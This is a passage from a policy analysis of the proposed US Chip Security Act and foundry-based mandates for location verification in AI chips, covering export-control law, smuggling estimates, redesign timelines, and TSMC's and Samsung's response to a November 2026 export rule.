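The first requirement may use only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act becomes law, which in effect rules out new silicon. Only the optional later stage could lead to hardware changes, and the clause on physical changes would still leave that choice to the department.

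Earlier versions required more. U.S. Congress records show that the Senate bill gave the department 180 days to have chips "outfitted with" mechanisms for location verification. Rehman notes that by March 2026 the House committee's version allowed a year. That version also required companies to tell BIS when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had stayed out of forbidden countries. Under the June text, the final rule "may include" such a reporting duty.

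The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. In November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had discussed the measure with lawmakers but not endorsed it. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach it to the final defence bill in early December. Eastland, citing unnamed sources, reports that negotiators changed it very little. The final text had not yet been published at that point, so the exemption for foundries could still change.

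The Act's staffing also makes inspection at the foundry seem unlikely. The Congressional Budget Office expects BIS to need ten more employees, at an average of $240,000 a year each, to write regulations, process licences and find unlicensed exporters. That comes to $12 million over five years, none of it for examining chip designs.

Huizenga's text could also reward designers for adding security mechanisms. The department's first report, and the reports on stronger mechanisms, must include any recommendations for loosening the country limits on chips that carry such mechanisms. An earlier draft from August 2025, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, opened by arguing that supplying allies with advanced computing builds goodwill. If BIS loosened the limits for certified chips, a designer might pay for a laboratory certificate to gain access to markets such as Malaysia or the Gulf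 states, and the foundry could match the certificate to the layout without any mandate. BIS would still have to decide what counts as certified, which the June text doesn't define.

### Who supports built-in tracking

Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who once designed chips for physics experiments, has argued since 2025 that tracking needs little new technology. He told Reuters that Nvidia's chips already had much of the necessary technology built in, and independent experts Reuters interviewed agreed. His first plan also included a form of activation lock, which would have kept chips from starting without a valid export licence, but the June 2026 text moves away from it. According to CSIS, a draft of the Act also left intrusive measures such as throttling to a later study.

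The chip industry has opposed a mandate. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* rejected "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". In a joint letter, CCIA and other trade associations asked lawmakers to evaluate the options with industry and the National Institute of Standards and Technology before passing any requirement. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that a location function gives attackers another way into the systems that depend on the chips.

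Supporters answer that the industry has set an impossible test. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund notes that the trade associations want the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" before Congress requires it, but oppose the deployment that would validate it. It also quotes Nvidia saying that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop". The security objection is stronger against functions that can disable a chip than against a signed reply to a timing message, which uses a key the chip already holds.

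Nvidia's position has shifted. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, published a post rejecting back doors and kill switches in its chips. Foster now says Nvidia staff told him in technical discussions "yeah, of course we can do this" about the Act's requirements. They put nothing in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced a tracking requirement for foreign cloud companies that specialise in AI computing. These companies must adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes as free. Nvidia also plans site inspections after delivery, though TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia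 GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no stated penalty for customers that refuse.

Chinese regulators objected to chip tracking before any requirement for it existed. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. In the following weeks Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20. The objection may also have helped China's own chipmakers, but it gave Nvidia a commercial reason to keep any tracking function optional and open to inspection.

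### Whether BIS needs a new law

BIS can already attach conditions to a licence. The Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department impose conditions on both American and foreign companies, demand compliance measures, and require, as far as feasible, that controlled items carry identification to aid enforcement. A signed chip identity closely fits that last power. The Congressional Budget Office takes a similar view of the security mechanisms in the new bill. It doesn't count new licence requirements as mandates because exporters of AI chips already need licences, with no presumption that BIS will approve them. This budgetary classification doesn't settle what BIS may do.

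The government has used export permission to shape product design before. In December 1996 the Commerce Department let companies export encryption products with 56-bit keys for a limited period if they committed to developing products with key recovery, which would let the authorities obtain a user's key. It abandoned the policy within a few years because of industry opposition and limited take-up, not because of a court ruling.

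Licence conditions apply only to companies that need a licence. When TSMC ships chips for Nvidia, AMD or any other approved company, the designer's identity doesn't trigger a licence requirement, so a condition on foundry licences would miss most AI chips. BIS would first have to make the feature a condition of approved status, which it created by regulation and could narrow by regulation too.

A company that sued would find it hard to win. Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the usual court review of federal agencies, so a challenger must show that the agency clearly exceeded its powers. In 2022 a federal appeals court applied that standard when it refused to take Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, off the Entity List. Courts have since become less willing to accept an agency's reading of a statute, but that change matters less where Congress has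 removed the usual review.

How easily BIS could defend a mandate would probably depend partly on the feature's purpose. Location verification directly supports the existing export controls because it shows whether a chip is where its licence says it should be. A meter that limited the size of AI training runs everywhere would be harder to defend because it is less closely linked to exports, and BIS would have a much stronger legal position if a statute authorised it.

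If Congress passes the Chip Security Act with the June wording, a designer or foundry might argue that the foundry exemption shows Congress considered binding foundries and chose not to. BIS could reply that the exemption only means the Act does not direct it to bind foundries, and that another clause preserves its existing powers. BIS's argument appears stronger, but the uncertainty might still deter the agency, which took eighteen months to replace its last worldwide chip rule.

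Export powers also don't cover a chip that TSMC makes in Arizona, packages in the United States and sells to an American data centre. Few AI chips follow that route so far, because TSMC's advanced packaging is in Taiwan, but its planned American packaging plants would let more do so. Only a statute could require a feature in those chips. A statute would also last longer than a regulation, which a new administration can withdraw as quickly as BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule.

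### How soon a feature could reach shipped chips

A new circuit can only be added in a new generation of chips. The ranges below are rough estimates for a large AI processor, measured from the day the designer receives a final specification.

| Stage | Months |
|---|---|
| Adding the feature to the circuit description and testing it in simulation | 6–12 |
| Layout and final checks before tape-out | 6–12 |
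| Masks, first wafers and packaging of samples | 4–6 |
| Testing samples and correcting faults, with new masks if necessary | 3–10 |
| Production wafers, packaging and assembly into servers | 6–8 |
| Total | 25–48 |

Two to four years is fairly close to CNAS's estimate for hardening existing designs. If designers waited for a final rule in December 2027, the first chips with a new circuit would reach customers between early 2030 and late 2031. Nvidia has announced its Feynman generation for 2028, and its engineers will have settled much of that design before the department proposes its regulations.

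Designers can sometimes save time. A chip that already includes Caliptra or a similar root of trust may need only new connections. If the required gates are already on the die, the designer can sometimes change just the upper wiring layers, and the foundry can use the new masks on half-finished wafers it has in stock. If a processor has several dies, the feature could go into a smaller one that is quicker to redesign. Companies could probably do some of this work in about a year, but none of these changes adds a protected key store to a processor die that lacks one.

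Firmware can arrive within months, and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence shows how much it can do on existing chips. Nvidia made the tool generally available in May 2026 and says it covers more than 100,000 processors, a small fraction of the millions it has sold. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), an open-source program on the customer's server sends data from the processors to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The tool works with the Hopper (which includes the H100), Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin, it also uses cryptographic attestation to confirm that the hardware is genuine.

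The customer controls the server on which the program runs. The tool has no attestation for Hopper processors, so a dishonest operator could in principle send Nvidia false data. On newer processors, attestation still doesn't establish the location, and Nvidia hasn't said how it will confirm locations during an audit or when customers must comply. A signed reply to a landmark server, as in Avellar and Grunewald's prototype, would provide the missing location check.

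Nvidia can also press owners to install such an update by reserving newer software, repairs and support for chips that have it. That would work on a cloud company that depends on Nvidia's goodwill, but a smuggler's customer could keep the old firmware, disconnect the chips from the internet and go on using them.

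## What a control at the foundry misses, and what it costs

A foundry mandate would cover only new chips from companies that obey American law, and Chinese AI companies have other sources of computing power. According to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 rented chips in overseas data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power and smuggled chips another 7%. The November 2026 rule now targets both rented and smuggled chips. The remaining three-fifths would presumably come from chips bought legally or made in China.

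### Chips already in use

Epoch AI estimated early in 2026 that the AI chips sold so far had the combined computing power of more than 15 million H100s. A foundry rule can't add a circuit to any of them. Designers will also sell many more before a rule takes effect, since the first chips with a new circuit are unlikely to reach customers before 2030.

Old chips would gradually matter less. If the world's stock of AI computing power doubled every year, chips sold before 2030 would make up half of it at the end of 2030 and an eighth at the end of 2032, even if none wore out. But that eighth would still be far more computing power than a single laboratory needs to train a powerful model.

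The best answer for these chips is a firmware update if the owner will accept one, and rules on data centres if the owner won't. National Law Review explains that under the November rule, a company that sells AI chips without a licence must warn buyers that they will need permission from BIS if they later provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The duty to get that permission falls on the data centre's operator, with no role for the foundry.

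### Chips diverted or rented out after sale

Estimates of smuggling vary widely because successful smugglers leave few records. In 2025 CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China during 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules* repeats a claim by unnamed sources that smugglers have diverted 1.5 million Nvidia processors. It also mentions the suspicion that Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, helped divert $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, which Megaspeed denies. At about $30,000 a chip, $7.5 billion would buy 250,000 chips, so the 1.5 million figure would require several more diversions of that size and needs better evidence.

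The US government also cleared shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026). That is more than six times CNAS's median estimate for a whole year of smuggling.

Controlling who may order from a foundry does not stop the smuggling of Nvidia chips, because Nvidia is an approved designer and the chips are diverted after it sells them. Requiring location verification in the chips could help, since a chip in Shenzhen could not respond to a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur fast enough to appear to be in Malaysia. It would not help with rented chips, because a processor in a Malaysian data centre that trains models for a Chinese company is where its owner says it is and would pass the check.

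By the Institute for Progress's figures, location verification therefore addresses smuggling, the smaller of the two routes. But if the new limits on renting succeed, Chinese companies will have more reason to buy smuggled chips, and location verification will become more valuable than one would expect from the 7% figure.

### Features that stop working

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how many chips would have their governance features disabled or never switched on, because no mandate for them exists. Nvidia's attempt to limit cryptocurrency mining on a graphics card gives some idea of the problem. The GeForce RTX 3060, launched in February 2021, was meant to run at about half speed when mining Ethereum. Nvidia said that a secure exchange between the chip, its firmware and the driver software protected the limit. Within weeks the company accidentally published a test driver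 that removed it, and in 2022 a mining company, NiceHash, announced software that bypassed the limit on most cards of that generation.

The silicon in those cards did not change, so no inspection at the foundry would have predicted the failure. Operating licences that expire are the strongest protection, because an owner who disables the check also loses the renewals that keep the chip running. But a mistake by the designer could still remove the need for renewals, and the June text of the Chip Security Act discourages mechanisms that can stop a chip.

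### Chips from SMIC and other Chinese foundries

In theory, American law also applies to SMIC because SMIC uses American machines. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend processors anywhere in the world could break US export rules. But BIS can't inspect SMIC's plants, and SMIC has been on the Entity List since 2020, so it has much less American business to lose than TSMC.

Published estimates of Chinese output are uncertain. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026, and as many as 1.6 million dies across the Ascend range. Huawei could meet part of those targets with dies that TSMC had made for Sophgo. By SemiAnalysis's performance figures, 600,000 910Cs would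 equal about 470,000 H100s, or 3% of Epoch AI's estimate of the world total.

SMIC makes these processors mainly at 7 nm, about two generations behind the chips TSMC makes for Nvidia. In December 2025 TechInsights found that a Huawei phone processor was made with a denser SMIC process, though one still less dense than TSMC's 5 nm. Huawei also needs high-bandwidth memory, which the United States has restricted since December 2024. Other Chinese foundries work mostly at older nodes.

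The chip industry worries that American rules will send buyers to such suppliers. SIA told BIS in 2025 that export controls were already causing many foreign customers to switch to non-American chips, and that about 70% of the American industry's revenue comes from abroad. A buyer who dislikes tracking might switch too. For now, that buyer would get a slower chip from a company that can't meet demand in its home market, and using the chip might break US law. The case against switching will weaken if SMIC's output grows.

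Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) objects more broadly that "any single point of control will be circumvented". It argues that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek have made up for scarce chips with more efficient methods, though it accepts that the controls limit their computing power. But Chatham House wants governments to combine several controls, including identity checks on cloud customers. A foundry mandate could be one of them, and checks in the cloud would cover the rented chips that location verification can't.

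### What happened in November 2026

The best evidence of what a foundry control costs comes from the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule changed which customers need a licence and did not cover chip features, but it showed how foundries respond when a government gives them a new duty at short notice.

Three news organisations reported the consequences within days, all from unnamed sources. Nikkei Asia's account of shipments on hold at TSMC covered both Chinese and non-Chinese designers. On 19 November the Financial Times reported that TSMC and Samsung had told Chinese customers they would stop shipping certain processors while they applied for licences, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers*. A day later Reuters gave details of TSMC's internal guidance, from two people familiar with it. Its report, in The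 Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), describes these instructions:

- Staff must halt affected orders at 16 nm and below unless the customer obtains a US licence.
- Affected Chinese designers may generally still use the 28 nm and 40 nm processes, provided their chips need neither HBM nor advanced packaging.
- Staff must look more closely at where a customer operates, its parent company and large shareholders, its packaging company and its shipping routes.
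- These checks extend to orders placed through subsidiaries or intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and South-east Asia.

TSMC confirmed much less, telling Reuters that it was aware of the new regulations, would comply with them "as applicable" and did not comment on market rumours. It did not answer the Financial Times, and Samsung declined to comment, according to 世界新聞網's *美祭新出口管制 台積特定晶片暫停銷陸 三星同步喊卡*. The three accounts are consistent with each other and with the text of the rule, so some kind of halt almost certainly happened. Neither company has disclosed how many wafers or customers the halt affected.

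| Chips | What the reports support |
|---|---|
| AI processors from Chinese designers | TSMC halted affected orders. Samsung's customers include Baidu's chip unit Kunlun and ByteDance, but no report shows that it stopped shipping to either |
| Phone processors from Chinese designers | TSMC and Samsung told consumer electronics customers that shipments would pause |
| Qualcomm and MediaTek processors in Chinese phones | Probably unaffected, because both designers are approved |
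| Television and car chips | Many use 16 nm or newer nodes and so fall under the rule, but no report names a halted product |

The phone chips attracted the most attention. Social media posts claimed that TSMC had cut off Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo, which buy many of their main processors from Qualcomm and MediaTek. CafeF's *Không có "danh sách đen" nào*, published in Vietnam on 26 November, corrected the claim, explaining that the rule depends on where the chip's designer has its headquarters, not on who buys the phone. The chip exposed to the rule is XRING, which Xiaomi designs itself. TSMC reportedly makes it at 3 nm, though neither company has confirmed this to the press.

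The halt hurt products that the rule was probably not meant to stop. An industry insider told the Financial Times that the Commerce Department would likely grant licences for phone chips, but that the wait could seriously delay production. Nikkei's source expected delays for chip developers around the world.

Part of the cost came from how quickly the rule changed. BIS released the new rule only days before it took effect. Because a wafer takes about three months to make, the rule applied to chips that TSMC had started in August under the old one. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), goods already in transit could follow the old rules if they arrived within 30 days. For a shipment that left before 19 November, that period ends on 19 December. The exception did not cover wafers still in the factory.

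On 28 November, Kiến Thức's *TSMC siết đơn chip Trung Quốc, Xiaomi và OPPO bị ảnh hưởng?* still described customers as waiting for licences. By early December, neither foundry appears to have announced that shipments had resumed, and BIS does not appear to have announced any licences for them. If BIS approves phone chips before the new year, the episode will have delayed Chinese phone makers by a few weeks. If approval takes months, they may miss the launch of whole models.

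A feature mandate wouldn't have to cause the same disruption. It would require a finished feature in a known class of chips, and BIS could announce it years ahead. But the foundry would still have to decide which orders were for AI chips. If BIS reused the existing presumption, a small phone-chip designer would again have to prove that the mandate didn't apply to its chips.

### Why a foundry might refuse too many orders

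TSMC had several reasons to be strict in November, and a feature mandate would create similar ones. In civil cases, BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of an unlawful export transaction, even if a customer deceived the company. TSMC keeps roughly 60% of its revenue as gross profit, so if it expected the maximum fine, a doubtful order would lose money on average once the chance of a fine passed about 30%. If the fine were half the value of the sales, as Bosch's was, the order would make money even if a fine were certain.

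Fines alone therefore can't explain so much caution. The greater danger for TSMC is losing American machines and spare parts, and a small order carries as much of that risk as a large one but earns less profit. A start-up that wants a few prototypes also needs much the same background check as a customer spending $500 million, so refusing the start-up is the easy choice.

TSMC's reported guidance looks cautious in this way. The presumption doesn't cover ordinary 28 and 40 nm chips, but TSMC told staff to exclude HBM and advanced packaging from Chinese orders at those nodes too. Separate American controls on HBM may explain part of this. The extra checks on subsidiaries in Europe and Japan will also delay some companies that are entitled to order.

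SIA addressed the problem for small orders in its 2025 comments, asking BIS to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, test chips that foundries make to check their own processes, and multi-project wafers. If BIS wanted a limit for the shared wafers, SIA suggested 600 dies or 10 wafers per run for each end user.

The request for shared wafers seems safe, although BIS would need to limit repeat orders. Even 600 dies as powerful as an H100 would have a total TPP of 9.5 million, less than the 12 million that the November rule lets a data centre provide to Chinese companies without a licence. The 10-billion-transistor exemption is riskier. At the H100's ratio of performance to transistors, a chip of that size could have a TPP of nearly 2,000 and still be controlled under 3A090.a, so a determined buyer could order large numbers of them.

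Clear rules are the strongest reply to the worry about refusals. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presented the 2025 rule partly as help for foundries that wanted to comply, and a test with a definite answer protects an honest foundry. A feature mandate could go further if BIS promised not to penalise a foundry that had checked a valid certificate against the layout file. The designer or laboratory that signed a false certificate would then be liable. Without that promise, foundries would have a strong reason to demand more proof than the law requires.

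### Secrets and lost sales

Requiring foundries to analyse layouts would give more of their employees access to customers' secrets. Insiders are a risk even at a company as careful as TSMC. In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors detained current and former TSMC employees on suspicion of taking information about its 2 nm process. That information was TSMC's own, but an employee could also copy a customer's netlist. Comparing hashes or inserting a standard block would avoid most of this risk.

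Lost sales are a limited problem for TSMC. Customers in China supplied about 11% of its revenue in 2024, and part of that came from older nodes that the rule doesn't cover. Demand for its newest wafers exceeds supply, so it can offer cancelled 3 nm capacity to other customers. Investors are nervous nonetheless. Foreign shareholders now own about 68% of TSMC, the lowest share since 2005, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia fallout hastens global investor exodus from TSMC shares* (2026). The article lists export curbs among several causes, along with tension with China and doubts about Nvidia's orders. TSMC's shares in Taipei have still risen about 50% in 2026.

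The same rule would cost Samsung more than TSMC, because Samsung's foundry has fewer customers at advanced nodes and less unmet demand to replace lost orders. A government that wants an alternative to TSMC has to take that into account.

### Taiwan and South Korea

The new duties BIS set for foundries in November changed what engineers in Hsinchu and Hwaseong could ship that same week. Neither the Taiwanese nor the South Korean government appears to have protested publicly by early December, perhaps partly because both depend on the United States for their security. Taiwan also plans to control AI chips itself.

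The complaints have come from industry. The ETNews report by 이 names the five smaller Korean companies on the approved packaging list, Doosan Tesna, LB Semicon, Nepes, SFA Semiconductor and Steco, which stand to lose business from designers that used to rely on their transistor counts. Less than two years after these companies met Washington's conditions for approval, that approval had lost much of its value.

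Foreign governments also have trouble planning around American policy, which Chatham House calls "inconsistent and mercurial". The Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, later allowed sales of H200s to China with a 25% tariff, and tightened controls again in November 2026. WilmerHale reads the unusual announcement of the November rule, which credits the Treasury and the National Security Council, as a sign that American agencies disagreed about issuing it. A feature mandate would need designers and foundries to commit to a circuit years before the first chip ships, so reversing the mandate halfway through would waste much of their work.

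China can put pressure on the same companies, because TSMC makes 16 nm chips in Nanjing and Samsung makes memory in Xi'an. Since 2021 Chinese rules have let the government forbid compliance with foreign laws it considers unjustified, and let Chinese companies sue for losses caused by those who comply anyway. After the November rule, China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures but kept its truce with Washington, and on 24 November it extended a pause on export curbs for gallium, germanium and antimony. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, said China's response would depend on the harm to Chinese companies. Washington also has leverage over these plants, because since January 2026 TSMC and Samsung have needed annual American licences to supply them with American equipment.

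A mandate would change little legally, because TSMC and Samsung already obey American rules on every advanced wafer. It would cause more political strain, because a mandatory tracking circuit in a Taiwanese product would be a more visible foreign instruction than a customer list. The strain would be smaller if Taiwan and South Korea adopted the requirement in their own law. Their officials could then inspect the plants, negotiate the standard and give local designers somewhere to appeal. The SIA has asked for this kind of alignment on export controls in general.

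### Foundry or designer

Foundries receive every order for advanced chips, including orders from companies unknown to regulators, but they know little about the chips they make. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) says that foundries had difficulty determining the correct export category of their customers' chips, which is easier than determining whether a location check works.

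The chip designer wrote the firmware, controls the keys and can demonstrate the governance check on a finished chip. But it earns money from the buyers the check is meant to constrain, so it has reasons to interpret a requirement narrowly or describe a weak feature as adequate.

Nvidia's lawyer, Tim Teter, gave lawmakers an example on 2 December 2026. According to a summary from the House Foreign Affairs Committee, the Commerce Department had shown Nvidia its proposed conditions for selling H200s to China. Nvidia then collected edits from Alibaba and ByteDance, and Teter joined a call with American agencies to pass on the Chinese companies' position. The Straits Times notes that it isn't clear whether the department accepted any of the changes. The department had requested the call, and companies often consult customers about rules. But an agency that relied on Nvidia alone to judge which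 tracking function was practical would get advice influenced by the companies it wanted to track.

Criminal penalties and tests on purchased chips discourage a large American designer from lying outright, but a front company may have no chips on sale and no executives within reach of an American court. The foundry matters most for front companies because it can refuse to make their chips until someone else has examined the design.

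Foundries could also give BIS an independent check on the large designers, without inspecting chip layouts, by reporting how many dies they deliver. At present TSMC sends BIS quarterly quantities only for designers in the "authorized" category. The reports leave out those in the "approved" category, including Nvidia and AMD, which design most AI chips. If foundries reported those deliveries too, BIS could compare them with the designers' sales and with the number of chips that had responded to a location check.
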